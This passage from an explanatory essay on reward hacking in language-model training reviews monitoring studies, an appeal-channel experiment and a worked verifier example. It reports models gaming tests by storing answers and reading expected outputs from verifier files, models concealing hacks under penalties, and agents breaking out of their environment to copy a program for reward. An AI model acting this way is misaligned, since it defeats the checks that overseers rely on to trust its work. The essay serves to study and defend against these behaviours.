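Better monitoring helps. Wong and colleagues used a stronger judge, made it flag more outputs and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In a task where the model wrote biographies and gained reward by inventing facts, these changes reduced hacking by 86.2 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. The simple judge had not reduced hacking at all. The Qwen team also found a large fall in known shortcuts. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let graders score some models' written reasoning during training, and presented evidence that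 this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Penalties can therefore lead models to conceal hacking, but they don't always do so.

Designers can reduce a model's reasons for cheating as well as its opportunities. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed and exploited their environment when the tools they needed were missing or broken, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Training sometimes rewarded this. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke through to the original, copied it and earned a positive reward. Working tools and a properly isolated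 original would have removed both the reason and the opportunity to cheat. The difficulty of the problems also affects cheating. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to hack in every unmonitored run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set.

Repairs have drawbacks too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises earlier results in which hiding the tests from an agent reduced both cheating and honest success. A repair also fixes only the flaw that somebody has found, and OpenAI's models found a second way to cheat within days of losing the first. The evidence favours repairing the task wherever possible and withholding reward from known hacks in the meantime. Larger penalties make most sense for behaviour that a designer can detect reliably but can't prevent. Wong and colleagues likewise conclude that monitoring can't replace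 careful design of the environment.

### A right of appeal

Some faults are easiest to find while doing the task, so the designer can let the model report them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested this on the nine *EvilGenie* problems whose tests are faulty. The study gave eight models from five developers a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority, a written policy against editing tests and storing answers, or both. Each result comes from 360 runs.

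| What the model had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The share of problems solved hardly changed, at 50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both, and 153 out of 154 reports named the actual fault. But Gomez offered the tool only on faulty problems, so the experiment didn't measure how often models would report sound ones. Even with both measures, the models filed a report in only 26.4% of runs. Gomez also told the models in the instructions that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so some of the effect may come from this advice rather than the tool.

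These models were no longer being trained, and training could change how they use such a channel. Gomez notes that OpenAI now proposes to reward models during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. The SpecGuard calculations showed that a fixed reward for reports can let a model increase its reward by filing false ones.

One remedy would be to make the policy state how likely its appeal is to succeed. Let $q$ be the stated probability, and let $o$ be 1 if a reviewer upholds the appeal and 0 if not. The designer deducts $(q-o)^2$, a measure known as the Brier score. If the appeal really has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the average deduction is

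$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. With a 30% chance of success, an honest 0.3 costs 0.21 on average and an exaggerated 0.9 costs 0.57. This rule never penalises silence, though, so the policy could avoid all deductions by never appealing. The designer would also have to penalise silence on planted broken tasks, or ask for a probability at random moments when the policy hasn't appealed.

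A fuller appeals system would require the policy to attach evidence that someone could check, such as the path of a missing file, or ask a precise question about an ambiguous term. A separate reviewer would decide the appeal, because the original verifier would probably repeat its mistake. Hard cases would go to slower and more expensive reviewers, and eventually to a person. The system would also record past hacks for use in new tests and audit a few outputs at random, even when nobody had objected to them. After finishing, the policy could also report its own shortcuts for a separate reward. That reward would have to leave the task score unchanged, because otherwise the policy might cheat so that it had something to report.

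Such a system is speculative, and every reviewer in the chain can be wrong. In the customer list example, the shop would have to decide the final appeal.

### Three rounds with the customer list

Suppose the shop's verifier starts with three visible tests that require exact lists. The designer saves a few programs from each round of training and runs every new version of the verifier on all the saved programs to see which verdicts change.

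In the first round, the designer reads some programs that passed and some that failed. The lookup table passed, and a program that sorts the names failed. The designer changes the verifier to generate new lists for every program, so the lookup table now fails. The shop confirms that order doesn't matter, so the designer also has the verifier sort both lists before comparing them, and the sorting program now passes. In the original group of eight, the lookup table's advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.77, and the sorting program's rises from −0.77 to +1.29.

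A few hundred steps later, the pass rate jumps. The designer examines 300 successful attempts, which gives a 95% chance of catching any trick used in 1% of successes. Some programs read the correct lists from a file that the verifier creates while they run. The designer moves the verifier to a separate environment and gives these programs no reward until the repair is ready. The audit also finds agents opening the old test files only to see how the shop formats its records. This is a fault in the prompt, so the designer adds the format to it.

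In the third round, the policy submits an appeal based on a list with two Anas who have different e-mail addresses. The prompt doesn't say whether they are one customer, so the designer asks the shop. The shop decides that the program should merge records if both the name and the e-mail address match. If only the name matches, the program should keep both records and return the pair on a second list for the staff to check. The designer adds this rule to the prompt and the tests at the same time.

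| Saved program | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each name | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Removes repeated names and sorts | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stores answers to the three tests | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reads the correct lists from a file | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Merges on name and e-mail, lists doubtful pairs | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

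The first two rounds correct the verifier, while the third changes the task. The programs in the top two rows were good answers to the old prompt, and they fail now only because the shop has since made a new decision. The designer shouldn't penalise them for that, so the designer keeps the old scores for outputs written for the old prompt and applies the new tests only to new outputs.

If an appeal then involves the flatmates' shopping assistant, the shop may need a week to decide whether the assistant is a customer. Until the shop decides, the designer can mark the case as unresolved and leave it out of training.
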